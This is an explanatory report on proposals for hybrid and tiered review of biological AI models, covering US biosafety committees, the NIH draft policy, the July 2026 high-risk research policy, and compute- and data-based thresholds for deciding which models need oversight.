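# Proposals for hybrid or tiered review of biological AI models

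## Biological AI models and the two kinds of review they fall between

A biological AI model is trained mainly on biological data, such as DNA or protein sequences, to predict or design biological material. Researchers use such models to look for medicines, enzymes and vaccines, but some biosecurity experts fear that the same models could help someone make a dangerous virus or toxin. Biosafety specialists, who review laboratory work with hazardous organisms, and AI evaluators, who test what models can do, both have skills relevant to this risk. Yet a biological AI model can go from grant to public release without review by either profession. Over the past few years, researchers, institutes and governments have proposed ways to close this gap. Some proposals involve both professions in a single decision, and some make review stricter as the risk rises.

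Papers use different terms for these models. Many policy documents use the term "biological design tools", which *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (2023) describes as systems that learn from biological data and can help design new proteins or other biological agents. The term also covered tools that make predictions but don't design anything.

### What goes in and what comes out

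AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, is the best-known model for predicting protein structure. It predicts the three-dimensional shape into which a protein folds from the protein's amino acid sequence. It learned from several hundred thousand structures that biologists had worked out by experiment over decades.

Protein design works in the opposite direction. The user states features that a protein should have, and the model proposes one. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review of the field by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), describes how a model called ESM3 produced a working green fluorescent protein, a glowing molecule that biologists use as a marker. Only 58 percent of its sequence matched the closest known fluorescent protein.

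Given a stretch of DNA, a genome model can estimate what a mutation would do or write more sequence. In *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models*, Samuel King and colleagues at Stanford University and the non-profit Arc Institute used two such models, Evo 1 and Evo 2, to write whole genomes for bacteriophages, or phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria and are harmless to people. They used a small, well-studied phage as the template. Kovac, in *AI just created a virus not found in nature*, reported that of nearly 300 designs that reached the laboratory, 16 produced working phages that killed the bacterium *E. coli*.

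A general-purpose model, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude, handles many kinds of tasks, including biology, and mostly takes in and returns ordinary language. This difference matters for safety because developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, which only works when a request is made in words and its purpose is discernible. A genome model receives a string of letters. It cannot infer what the user intends or refuse a request, as Chan and colleagues point out, so most of the protection has to come from outside the model.

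Experts also worry about the two kinds of model for different reasons. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) summarises a June 2025 roundtable of more than 50 specialists. Several thought that general-purpose models lower the barrier for people with little training, while others were more concerned that specialised biological tools expand what skilled people can attempt. But the two kinds of model are getting harder to separate. Chan and colleagues cite a case in which Claude designed proteins to bind to a chosen target without human steering, and laboratory tests confirmed that they worked. Language models can also operate biological models as tools, and a review of either model alone would miss what they can do together.

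### Who holds the model

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and whoever holds them can run and alter the model without oversight. Some developers publish the weights, which makes the model "open-weight". Others keep the model on their own computers and offer a hosted interface (API), so they can monitor and limit its use. A hosted interface also allows managed access, sometimes called structured access, in which only users who meet stated criteria may use the model or its fuller versions.

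Chan and colleagues consider this choice the most consequential control, because monitoring, output checks and the power to withdraw access work only while the developer runs the model. They cite an inventory of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools from 76 countries. Its compilers closely examined 57 advanced tools and found that 82.5 percent had at least one open-source component. The open component is not always the weights, so this figure overstates the share of models that can no longer be withdrawn. It still suggests that, for much of the field, a review that starts after release is too late to change who has the model.

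### A committee for experiments, an evaluator for models

Biosafety means preventing accidental exposure to, or release of, harmful biological material. Biosecurity means preventing the theft or deliberate misuse of biological material, knowledge or tools. Some measures serve both, such as locking a freezer and allowing only trained staff to open it. *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, from the research organisation GovAI, emphasises this overlap. It argues that the debate about AI has focused on misuse and neglected accidents, even though AI is likely to lead more people to attempt more ambitious experiments.

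In the United States, the main local reviewer is the institutional biosafety committee (IBC), which reviews and approves a research institution's laboratory work with biological hazards. The IBC framework is nearly 50 years old. In its *Request for Comment* (2026), the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of biomedical research, ranks IBCs beside the committees for human subjects and for animal care. An IBC starts from a planned experiment and asks which organism or genetic material the researchers will handle, what containment the room provides, and whether the staff are trained for the work.

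Model evaluation tests what a model can do and whether its safeguards hold. Evaluators set the model tasks, compare its answers with those of experts or of people working without it, and try to get past its safeguards. Most of these methods were developed for chatbots. *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), a consensus study by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, noted a distinct lack of empirical work on the biosecurity risks of biological tools, since most published assessments had dealt with general chatbots.

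Biosafety specialists and AI evaluators each have expertise the other lacks. Biosafety specialists understand how experiments go wrong, which pathogens need which precautions, and how hard it can be to turn a plausible idea into a living organism. But they review one project at one institution, and their training doesn't prepare them to judge what a model could produce for thousands of other users. AI evaluators can measure a model's abilities across many tasks and know how easily safeguards can fail. But a high score on a computer task may not predict success in the laboratory, and judging whether it does requires laboratory experience.

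Suppose a university group trains a protein model on public data and posts the weights online. This is in silico research, meaning research done only on a computer. Because the group handles no organism, it is not required to go to the institutional biosafety committee (IBC). NIH's proposed policy would extend oversight from engineered genetic material to biohazards in general, but it applies to research "in laboratory settings", according to NIH's *Draft Policy Table of Changes* (2026). The usual AI evaluators may never look at the model either, because it is not a chatbot from a large AI company. If someone else later uses the model to design something hazardous and takes the design into a laboratory, their IBC, if they have one, may review the experiment.

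In a paper for the Federation of American Scientists roundtable, Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute described the convergence of AI and biotechnology as falling "between regulatory silos" because biosecurity law concentrates on pathogens and physical materials, and AI governance is still young. Filippa Lentzos, who studies biosecurity at King's College London, told Pappas in *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. What could go wrong?* that there is already plenty of regulation for laboratories and pathogens, and that the challenge is to connect it to the new ability to design biology digitally.

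### From the grant to the laboratory

A model and its outputs pass through several hands on the way to anything physical, and a check could sit at each handover.

| Stage | What happens | Where a check could sit |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | A funder pays for a dataset or a model | Grant terms that require a risk assessment before work starts |
| Training | Developers choose data and train the model | Data exclusion: leaving chosen data, such as the genomes of certain viruses, out of training |
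| Testing | Developers or outsiders probe the finished model | Model evaluation, with biologists judging the results |
| Release | The developer publishes the weights or opens a hosted interface | A decision on how openly to release, including managed access |
| Design | A user asks the model for a protein or genome | Logging of use and screening of outputs, if the provider still runs the model |
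| DNA order | The user sends a sequence to a synthesis company, or makes the DNA on a benchtop machine | Synthesis screening: checking orders for synthetic DNA or RNA, and the customers who place them, before the material is made or shipped |
| Laboratory work | Staff build the design and test it | IBC review of the experiment, its containment and its staff |

Synthesis screening has traditionally compared ordered sequences with known harmful ones. AI design makes that method less reliable, because a new sequence can have the same function as a known harmful one without closely resembling it. The proposed remedy is function-based screening, which judges a sequence by its predicted function as well as its similarity to known harmful sequences.

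Checks near the top of the table act before anyone has the model, but reviewers must guess at uses nobody has thought of. Further down, reviewers can examine a specific sequence or experiment, but they catch only people who buy from a company that screens or work at an institution with a review committee. US policy currently favors the lower checks. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) notes that the national screening policy of November 2026 places duties on DNA suppliers and their customers, but not necessarily on model developers.

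How far the later checks can be relied on depends partly on who the users are. *Know Your Scientist* (2026) argues for relying on institutions because they already vet their researchers, and because most biological design tools have no practical effect until someone validates the output in a laboratory, which usually requires an affiliation or a formal collaboration. GovAI is less comfortable with this because it expects AI to increase the number of "grey zone" actors, such as hobbyists and under-resourced laboratories, who mean no harm but work at the margins of standard protocols or outside them.

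### Hybrid review and tiered review

In hybrid review, biosafety or biosecurity experts and AI evaluators both take part in the decision. In tiered review, scrutiny increases with the judged risk of the model, data or request. A scheme can have either feature without the other. For example, an AI company that sorts users into three levels of access without involving a biologist has tiered review but not hybrid review.

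Biosafety has long worked in tiers. Laboratories operate at numbered biosafety levels, and only those at the highest may handle pathogens such as Ebola virus. Pappas reported that Doni Bloomfield, a law professor at Fordham University, and his colleagues want similar tiers for training data, with tighter access to data that could teach a model to make viruses more transmissible or more harmful. *Know Your Scientist* applies tiers to users instead. The lowest tier requires a verified identity and an accountable institution, and higher tiers monitor the model's outputs and the user's pattern of behaviour. GovAI's proposal is closer to a hybrid, since it would require biosafety certification for access to the riskiest models.

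Chan and colleagues argue against basing tiers on capability alone. They place protein design in a moderate tier, but move it up when the user also has access to DNA synthesis or when an automated system carries out the work. This seems right as biology, but it is awkward to apply at release because the reviewer cannot know what else future users will have.

### How dangerous are the models?

The National Academies committee examined three tasks of increasing difficulty. It found that AI tools can already design single molecules, including simple toxins, though someone must still build and test them. Altering an existing pathogen to make it more harmful is much harder. Models can predict some individual traits, but virulence and transmissibility arise from many interactions between pathogen and host, and the data are sparse and noisy. The tools available at the time could not design a new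 virus from scratch.

The committee concluded that AI tools could not be used to design and then build transmissible agents "with epidemic or pandemic potential", mostly because of a lack of data. AlphaFold succeeded at predicting the shapes of proteins because laboratories had measured and deposited those shapes for decades. No comparable data exist for viruses. Scientists have shared more than 15 million genome sequences of the virus that causes COVID-19, but they have measured how the variant behaves for only a small fraction of them.

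Elsewhere in the same chapter, the committee made the broader judgment that the tools could not design any self-replicating organism, such as a virus, from scratch. The phage work that King and colleagues posted in September 2025 and published in *Science* in August 2026 is a partial counterexample, since they started from a template and the resulting phages are more than 90 percent similar to known ones. The narrower conclusion about epidemic agents has held up better, because Chan and colleagues found no published study in which AI designed a new human pathogen and experiments confirmed it.

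Scientists interpreted the phage results differently. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, Jordi García Ojalvo, a systems biologist at Pompeu Fabra University, thought the danger was lower than with ordinary language models because the team had to test each genome in the laboratory and most failed. Simon Jackson of Waikato University added that half of the working phages had acquired mutations, so evolution may have helped make them work. Simon Clarke of the University of Reading was more uneasy. The team had used models trained without data on viruses that infect people, but Clarke saw no guarantee that others would be as careful. In a passage quoted by Common Dreams, Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University wrote that the ability to compose viral genomes now exists and "the governance to safely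 steer it does not".

The strongest concerns are about future tools. CSIS, a Washington think tank, warns in *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* that future design tools could help people develop more harmful or entirely new pathogens on an epidemic scale. A common reply is that these designs exist only on a computer. Lynda Stuart, who co-chaired the National Academies study, told the workshop behind *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (National Academies, 2025) that designs are hypotheses, and become a concern as biological agents only once someone transfers them into the physical world. To do that, a person has to obtain the DNA, turn it into something that functions, and test whether it behaves as predicted. A weapon would also require production and delivery at scale, where the study found no fundamental change in recent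 years.

The committee's reply that AI models leave the bottleneck in physical production untouched is sound, but weaker than it was. The models do not make bench work easier, but they can reduce the number of attempts needed. Kaelber (2026), in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, reports that roughly one in a thousand designs for proteins that must bind to a target worked in 2022, and about half did by 2025, which puts real progress within reach of a small team. Kaelber, who works on AI-accelerated bioengineering, rejects both the prediction of a civilisation-ending supervirus and the view that AI adds nothing to what the best humans can do. He thinks that AI already helps moderately skilled people change existing viruses, that it cannot invent new ones from scratch, and that nobody can make a virus without access to vital parts of the biology supply chain.

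The National Academies listed developments that would raise concern, including accurate prediction of transmissibility, AI design of fully replicating infectious agents, and designs that no longer need laboratory testing. The phages already meet the second criterion if it is read literally, though they infect only bacteria. The committee favoured an "if-then" approach, and a participant at the later workshop suggested that if a model can design a novel pathogen with high fidelity, an expert review should precede publication. It is unclear how much warning such a trigger would give. Allison Berke of the research organisation RAND told Pappas that researchers do not have a good sense of whether the first signs of viral design ability would mean full ability within a year or six months. This uncertainty favours triggers that reviewers revisit as new test results come in over tiers whose boundaries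 stay fixed for years.

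## Biosafety committees and research done only on a computer

In the United States, an institutional biosafety committee (IBC) gets its authority from a condition on NIH funding. An institution that receives this funding and works with recombinant or synthetic nucleic acids (DNA or RNA that scientists have spliced together or made chemically) must follow the NIH Guidelines and register a committee with the agency. The Guidelines cover physical molecules, so they do not apply to a DNA sequence in a computer file or to a model that generates such sequences.

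### What a committee approves

A review begins with the researcher's description of the experiment. In *Examining Biosecurity at the Intersection of AI and Biology* (2025), testimony to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives, Jassi Pannu of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security explained that the current Guidelines assume the researcher deliberately chooses each genetic change. Reviewers can use those changes to work out the organism's risk group and the category of experiment, and then the precautions.

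Risk groups run from 1 to 4 and reflect how severe a disease is, how easily it spreads and whether vaccines or treatments exist. Biosafety levels also run from 1 to 4 but describe the laboratory. The two numbers often match, but they can differ because a risk group 3 organism may need more or less containment depending on what the staff will do with it.

The committee cannot currently delegate a decision to one member. It needs NIH's agreement before it lowers containment for any project, and the institution must report significant accidents and violations to NIH within 30 days, or immediately for certain exposures. Since June 2025, institutions have had to post minutes of committee meetings online, according to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*, the agency's guide to current requirements.

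NIH's draft biosafety policy, published in August 2026, would require a committee to have at least five members able to assess biohazards, including at least two from outside the institution to represent the surrounding community. An institution with laboratories at the two highest biosafety levels would also have to appoint a biological safety officer as a voting member. Approvals would last no more than three years, after which the researcher would have to submit a new application. Researchers would also need approval before making any change that might affect the safety assessment.

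### The NIH draft and organisms designed with AI

The draft would replace the Guidelines altogether. NIH wrote it after six regional listening sessions and more than two hundred comments. Its wider scope includes disease-causing organisms in their natural form; genetically modified cells, viruses and organisms other than plants; toxins; and prions, which are misfolded proteins that cause brain disease. It would apply to all such research at any institution with NIH funding, even when someone else pays for the project.

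Committees would have more to oversee, so NIH would let them spend less time on low-risk work. The draft sorts research into three tiers, as NIH describes them:

| Who must approve | Examples |
|---|---|
| NIH and the IBC | Emerging, novel or animal-borne agents for which no risk group or containment recommendation exists; first requests to handle risk group 3 or 4 agents at lower containment |
| The full IBC | Natural risk group 3 and 4 agents; many genetically modified cells, viruses and organisms; prions; the most tightly regulated toxins |
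| One IBC member or a small group | Natural risk group 2 agents; well-characterised cell lines; less dangerous toxins |

The NIH policy uses tiered review in the ordinary biosafety sense, and none of its tiers covers AI models. NIH defines laboratory research as work inside facilities at biosafety levels 1 to 4, or their equivalents for animals. Data centres have no biosafety level, so the policy would not cover training a genome model or using it to design a virus that nobody builds.

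AI comes up in the definition of a novel agent, which is a deliberately designed agent that does not exist in nature. NIH's examples include organisms made by synthetic biology "in conjunction with artificial intelligence". If the standard US biosafety handbook gives no risk group or containment level for a novel agent, the researcher would need approval from both NIH and the institutional biosafety committee before starting.

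The definition partly meets a request Pannu made in December 2025, eight months before the draft appeared. Pannu wanted Congress to make NIH specify when a human biosafety expert reviews genetic changes proposed by a generative model, and how that expert decides on precautions. No researcher has chosen these changes one by one, and the model may draw on anything in its training data. Under the draft, the review comes before laboratory work begins, and a local committee would not have to decide alone how to contain something nobody has handled before.

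It is less clear how the rule would apply to a real project. King and colleagues used AI to design new phages, then built them. But the phages infect only bacteria, and the draft covers only research with a known or potential risk to human health, so a committee could reasonably place them outside the top tier or outside the policy. That may be the right result for a harmless phage. It also means that the strictest tier depends more on how hazardous the organism is than on the use of AI, and someone has to judge that hazard before the organism exists.

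For organisms assembled from several sources, NIH would have researchers and committees consider first the risk group of each source, then the functions the sequences may encode, and then the chance that the parts do something together that none does alone. They would start by assuming that each sequence works as it did in its original host. This approach suits a chimera, an organism assembled from known parts, and it suits the phages reasonably well because the team started from a known template. It would help a committee much less with a sequence that has no obvious source, because the assessment would then depend mostly on the predicted function, and that prediction might come from another AI model.

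The draft also does not specify whether a committee should approve a project with hundreds of designs, such as King's, once as a programme or ask to see every design. The general requirement to seek approval for changes that affect the safety assessment would apply, but the researcher would have to notice that a new batch of designs is such a change.

NIH closed comments on its draft policy on 19 October 2026. It had asked about "inadvertent gaps in oversight", among other things, which allowed respondents to raise computational work. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes for researchers, listed the draft as still under consideration in late November. The policy would take effect six months after publication, even if NIH finalised it without changes.

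### The July 2026 policy on high-risk research

IBCs deal mainly with accidents. A separate line of US policy covers experiments that might be too dangerous to do at all, or whose results others could misuse. The current version is the *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (United States Government, 2026), which is dated 20 July and was released by the White House on 28 July.

The policy bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. This is work that makes a biological agent more dangerous in one of seven ways, such as by helping it spread more easily or resist treatment, and that could seriously harm society. Research that could have such a result may still receive funding, but only after extra review.

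The lead scientist must first decide whether a proposal falls into either category and attest to the answer in writing. If the proposal might, the scientist works with the institution's review entity on an initial analysis of risks and benefits before applying for the grant. Earlier US policies also required such a committee. Under the July policy, the committee must have at least five members with expertise in the life sciences. The government encourages but does not require institutions to include people from the local community and the IBC.

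If a funding agency is seriously considering the proposal, the scientist and the review entity write a full assessment and a plan to reduce the risk. The plan has to show how the team will avoid dangerous gain-of-function research, not just how it would do such research safely. The agency sends both documents to an independent third-party review body, a single panel for the whole federal government, which should make its recommendation within 90 days "to the extent practicable". In an emergency, or for work critical to national security, agency heads can ask for an expedited review, which should take no more than 30 days. After the review, the agency decides whether to fund the project. If the project goes ahead, the review entity checks it at least once a year.

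Institutions that break the rules can lose their federal funding and become ineligible for life sciences grants for up to five years. The third-party body may audit up to a quarter of the attestations in which scientists reported no problem.

#### Where a computer design comes into scope

The policy applies to any proposal that includes plans to create or modify a biological agent in a way that meets either gain-of-function definition, even if the idea came from a computer. Purely computational (in silico) research is "not prohibited", and the government expressly includes developing models and using software to design new biological agents in this category. The exception is research that involves an entity of concern, meaning an institution or person on a government list, or work in a country on that list.

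A design therefore comes into scope when someone proposes to build it. Before then, the rules on computational work depend on who takes part, not on what the model can do. A US university may not use federal money to develop even a modest genome model with a laboratory in a country of concern, but it may develop a far more capable one alone. The policy has no specific rule against then posting the weights online, where the foreign laboratory could download them, although it includes a general instruction to avoid releasing information that would compromise national security.

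Research done only on a computer is not prohibited, and it could also avoid all but an initial review. Institutions with federal funding must check all their life sciences research, which the government says includes bioinformatics, against the policy's definitions. But both gain-of-function categories require work with a biological agent, which means a microorganism, infectious material, a toxin or some component of these. The developer of a protein model could truthfully attest that the project involves none of them, which would end the review.

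For everything short of that, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy is to convene an interagency group to monitor advances where AI and biology meet. The policy sets no deadline for the group's first meeting, does not require it to publish, and gives it no power to hold up a project. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* overstated this role by presenting the group as a new oversight body that would review how scientists use the technology. The Office must review the whole policy at least every four years, which is a long interval in a field that moves this fast.

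#### What changed from the 2024 policy

The July 2026 policy replaced a 2024 policy on pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential and on dual-use research, which is research with legitimate aims whose results could also be used to do harm. The 2024 policy encouraged, but did not require, institutions to oversee computational models that could directly enable the design of a dangerous agent. The new policy drops that recommendation, though it has a firmer rule about building AI-generated designs.

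The new policy fits AI design better in another respect. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) describes a move away from frameworks built around a limited list of pathogens and towards the likely consequences of the research. A definition based on consequences can cover a newly designed virus, which would not be on any list. This change had partly begun in the 2024 policy, which defined its most serious category without reference to the starting organism.

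The drawback is that the policy's wording is vague. Even some scientists who favour tighter regulation feared that it would confuse the rules on what the government will fund, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). The policy defines "potential" as a likelihood that relevant experts consider non-trivial. Experts can apply that test to an experiment resembling earlier ones, but two competent virologists might well disagree about a sequence from a generative model.

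Much of the system is not yet running. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice to grant holders, kept research already flagged as potentially dangerous on hold until the agency set its own requirements. The third-party body was due by mid-October 2026 and guidance for institutions by mid-November. In late November, Harvard Medical School still listed the flagged projects as paused and advised institutions to watch for guidance. Institutions must have review entities that meet the new policy's definition by mid-January 2027.

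### Proposals to bring models into review

The most direct proposal comes from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, where Pannu works. Its short briefing for Congress, *Artificial Intelligence and Biotechnology (AIxBio)*, recommends extending federal dual-use oversight to in silico research and to the private sector. The centre considers the present risks low and wants narrow rules for models that could lead to a pathogen capable of causing mass casualties worldwide. It also recommends standards for model evaluation and a process for deciding which sensitive datasets need managed access.

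The argument for this is partly about consistency. Pannu told Congress that developers often release new biological models without basic safety assessments, which would be unacceptable elsewhere in the life sciences. A virologist who wants to alter a pathogen has to consider misuse before starting, but a colleague who trains a model that could suggest the same alteration does not. Dual-use oversight has always covered knowledge as well as organisms, and a trained model is a form of knowledge that strangers can use to answer new questions.

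*Response to NIST Request for Information (RFI) on Safety Considerations* (Curtis, Johnson and colleagues, 2024) argues on behalf of protein designers that the check belongs at the physical step, and urges the government to make stronger synthesis screening a priority. The strength of the Hopkins proposal is that it could act earlier, before a model's release.

The briefing's proposal leaves out a good deal, including who would review the models. The existing definitions also would not cover models as written, because they all start from work with a biological agent. Oversight of models would need another trigger, such as a list of worrying capabilities, which Pannu suggests the government revise at least every six months.

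GovAI's proposals mostly aim to make the laboratories that use the models safer, rather than to regulate the models themselves. GovAI argues that laboratory accidents are common but usually limited in their effects, that deliberate misuse is rarer but often worse, and that good biosafety prevents some of both. It proposes biosafety certification for users of the riskiest models. Its other priorities are a central registry of AI-related incidents and near misses, attention to biosafety standards from insurers, funders and investors, and physical containment standards for "self-driving" laboratories, where software runs experiments with little human involvement. The containment standards would include conditions under which an experiment must stop for review.

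The NIH draft would create a national centre to collect confidential reports of near misses. NIH promises not to use these reports for enforcement unless an infection or a release into the environment has occurred. If the centre also recorded whether an AI model had designed the organism or planned the experiment, it could begin to test GovAI's main claim, a plausible forecast that AI will raise the total number of accidents by increasing the amount of ambitious work.

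GovAI describes biosafety as a foundation and does not offer it as a substitute for measures against deliberate catastrophe. This caution is warranted because a certificate does not control how people use a model that anyone can download.

### Whether committees could do the job

If Congress or NIH sent models to the existing committees, most would not know how to review them. NIH would require knowledge of biological safety and containment on an IBC, and the July policy requires life scientists on the institutional review entity. The third-party body's list of fields is longer, from microbiology and clinical medicine to law enforcement and ethics, and includes cybersecurity but not machine learning. ABSA International (2026), the main professional association for biosafety, lists biosafety officers, laboratory safety staff, veterinarians and regulatory specialists among its members, the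 people an institution would naturally turn to.

NIH would let institutions appoint extra members to an institutional biosafety committee (IBC), call in consultants, and give the committee duties beyond the policy's scope. On paper, a university could therefore ask its IBC to review models without waiting for federal rules to change. The third-party body can also add other fields of expertise as it sees fit. All of this is optional, though, and an institution has to recognise that it lacks expertise before it will seek it.

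One consultant may also not be enough, because biological models differ greatly in their inputs and outputs, as Curtis and colleagues point out. One model generates the backbone of a protein, another proposes amino acid sequences for a given backbone, and a third predicts the structure of a sequence the user supplies. These differences make a common test impractical. A local committee is poorly placed to design a new test for each model, but it could read results prepared by specialist evaluators and use its knowledge of biology to judge whether a predicted ability would matter in the laboratory.

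Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison have already done a similar review voluntarily. When they published a model trained on viral proteins, they included a risk-benefit analysis. They calculated what share of the viruses in the training data infect humans and other mammals, checked the data against two watchlists, and had independent experts consider the tool's impact before they released the code and weights. The analysis required knowledge of virology and the training data, and an IBC with one or two added members could review work of this kind.

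### Money, firms and paperwork

A harder problem is that the committees have authority only over federally funded research. The Congressional Research Service notes that the United States has no single overarching law on biosafety and biosecurity. Enforceable legal penalties exist mainly under the Federal Select Agent Program, which covers listed organisms and toxins. The rest of the oversight is a mixture of law, guidance and self-governance. Under the July policy, a company that takes no federal money is "strongly encouraged" to set up equivalent oversight. Failure to do so may count against it if it later seeks federal funding or contracts, but that gives little incentive to a company that never plans to seek them.

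The administration acknowledges the gap, saying in the policy that stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research would take further legislation. An interagency group is to look at options for privately funded work. The Hopkins centre has appealed to Congress to address the same gap. GovAI's suggestion about insurers and investors might reach some companies sooner because it needs no new law, but it depends on insurers deciding that biosafety affects their losses.

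The funding condition works rather well for universities. Both the NIH draft and the July policy cover research at a funded institution even when someone else pays for it, and a great many academic model builders work at such institutions. NIH could cover their work under its existing authority if, for a defined class of models, it removed the phrase about laboratory settings. This would not cover commercial developers or academics in other countries, so a funding rule alone might push the riskiest work towards places with less review.

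Another objection is the burden of review. NIH presents its draft partly as a way of "removing red tape", while the July policy requires annual training and a written attestation for every life sciences proposal. Adding all computational biology would make the few models that matter hard to find among thousands that do not. This objection is decisive against universal review but has less force against the current proposals, because the Hopkins centre and Pannu both want oversight of only a narrow set of advanced models, and NIH's delegated tier shows how one qualified person could clear the rest quickly.

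Curtis and colleagues warn that a small academic laboratory may lack the means to run a permanent system to control who uses its model. If a reviewer made such a system a condition of release, the laboratory might withhold the model from everyone. They ask for outside support wherever controls are justified. This seems fair, because a committee that can only approve or refuse release will be under pressure to approve it.

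### What protein designers think

Any such scheme would depend on the cooperation of people who build models, and they disagree. In November 2024, Curtis and colleagues surveyed members of Rosetta Commons, a consortium of more than 100 academic and private laboratories that develops protein design software. They collected about 54 responses, roughly three-quarters of them at a conference in Denmark.

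About half the respondents had come across at least one published article whose safety or security implications concerned them. Their answers covered the whole range on whether safety or security concerns sometimes justify limiting access to protein design tools, but most did not find the reasons developers had given for limiting access credible.

Some in the field doubted that safety was the only reason Google DeepMind withheld the weights of AlphaMissense, a model that predicts the effects of mutations. DeepMind also released AlphaFold 3 without its code or weights. After critics protested in an open letter, a DeepMind employee announced that the weights would follow within six months, which the critics took as a sign that the original justification had been weak. A review body that kept its reasoning secret would face the same suspicion. It would help to publish at least an outline of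 each decision, as institutional biosafety committees already do with their minutes.

The survey is small, mostly European and self-selected, and many respondents may use models without building them, so it cannot show what developers in general would accept. Its results are still a reason to have someone other than the researchers assess the risks. Most respondents felt confident that they could evaluate the safety and security implications of their own research. But when asked how they had done so, some described checking individual proteins for toxicity or allergic reactions, and none gave an example of assessing a model.

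Curtis and colleagues are open to outside help if it comes early. They propose advisory bodies and expert consultation for researchers who are still planning a model, and suggest that funders favour applicants who use them. Researchers would commit to an evaluation plan in advance, much as some scientists register their hypotheses before collecting data. The biosecurity assessments that Curtis and colleagues knew of had all begun after the main training was finished, and none had specified in advance which results would lead to restrictions. Early advice would be less burdensome than a late veto and less likely to antagonise researchers. But developers could ignore the advice without consequence unless a funder made it a condition of the grant.

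## Deciding which models need review

A funder that wanted to attach conditions to risky models would first need a way to identify them. Most biological AI models raise no serious concern, and there are too many for experts to examine each one. *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, lists 1,196 models released since September 2024, including the large language models that biologists use. *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage*, by Villalobos and Atanasov, reported just over 360 in an earlier version of the database, though part of the increase comes from a wider search.

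The proposed rules sort models by the computing power used to train them, the data they were trained on, or what they can do. Computing power is the easiest to measure but the least closely tied to harm. Capability is the most closely tied to harm, but there is no agreed way to measure it yet.

### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic steps, called floating-point operations, used to train a model. The Biden administration's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report a model to the Department of Commerce if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. The order did not forbid anyone to train or release a model. The Trump administration revoked it in January 2025. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues note in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* that developers have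 since built genome models above the 10²³ threshold, and that the European Union's AI Act excludes models used only for scientific research.

Compute is a practical way to decide which models need review because a developer knows roughly how much a training run will use, and an official can compare that figure with a fixed threshold. More compute has also generally meant more ability among chatbots. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* treats it as an open question whether the same is true of biological tools.

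*Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* (Rivera, 2025), a paper for the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC), argues that the amount of computation used to train a model does not track how consequential its abilities are. Training AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules, took about 1.38 × 10²³ operations, just above the threshold in the order. Training RFdiffusion, which designs new proteins, took about 2.14 × 10²⁰, roughly 650 times less. Rivera considers design the more consequential ability, yet the order would have covered only AlphaFold 3. Small models can also beat large ones on narrow tasks. In a public benchmark of how well models predict the effects of mutations, a model with a handful of parameters ranked tenth of 72, ahead of some much larger models.

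A rule based on training compute would be difficult to apply, because Epoch AI could estimate compute for only a small subset of the models in its database. Those estimates ranged from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁴ operations. Epoch AI also thinks the supply and quality of data limit biological models more than compute does. About one in five of the models started from an existing model, so the rule would have to specify whether the original model's training counts towards the total.

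These findings are a good reason not to rely on compute alone. But officials still have reason to watch the largest models, which may acquire abilities that nobody planned, and a compute threshold is a simple way to identify those models.

### Sensitive training data

Training data are a better guide to what a model will be able to do. Black, Webster and colleagues (2026) say the type of data is closely tied to a model's eventual capabilities, including those that worry biosecurity experts, and they propose sorting datasets into tiers on that basis.

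Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues (2024), in *AI and biosecurity*, an article in *Science*, combined data with compute. They wanted governments to begin by regulating only two classes of model:

- models trained with very large computing resources, for example more than 10²⁶ operations, on very large quantities of biological sequence or structure data;
- models trained with less compute on especially sensitive biological data that are not widely accessible, such as new data linking the genetic make-up of viruses to their capacity for pandemic spread.

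The example threshold in the first class, 10²⁶, would currently cover none of the specialised models whose compute is known, since the largest estimate Epoch AI reports is around 10²⁴. Unless a government chose a lower threshold, it would have to rely almost entirely on the second class to identify models for review.

About three months later, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, where several of the *Science* authors work, proposed a lower figure in its *Response to AISI's RFI on Safety Considerations* (2024), a submission to the US AI Safety Institute. It recommended scrutiny for any model that meets one of three conditions: its developer claims a capability of concern, its training data include highly sensitive biological data, or its training took more than 10²³ operations. The centre expected the compute figure to need regular revision. It also warned that the most potentially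 harmful models might be small ones with a particularly worrying ability, so small size alone could not exempt a model from review.

The centre defines highly sensitive data narrowly. The data must concern a pathogen that could cause a pandemic, or one that someone could reasonably be expected to modify into such a pathogen, and must contain certain kinds of information about how the pathogen functions. Most biological data meet neither condition, and the centre wants scientists to keep sharing them openly.

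A major advantage of a data rule is that a funder can apply it to a grant proposal, because a research group usually knows what data it will use before it trains anything. Checking which data the group used is harder. Epoch AI found that developers share the training data for only 46 percent of models. For the rest, reviewers have to rely on the developer's description. The Johns Hopkins centre asked the institute to develop tools that could detect sensitive data in a training set.

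The rule can also miss models that were not trained on sensitive data. The centre acknowledges mixed evidence on how far biological models can handle tasks outside their training data. And because Bloomfield and colleagues limit their second class to data that are not widely accessible, a smaller model trained on public pathogen data would fall outside it. This limit is defensible, since anyone could train a similar model, but it assumes that the most dangerous data are not already public.

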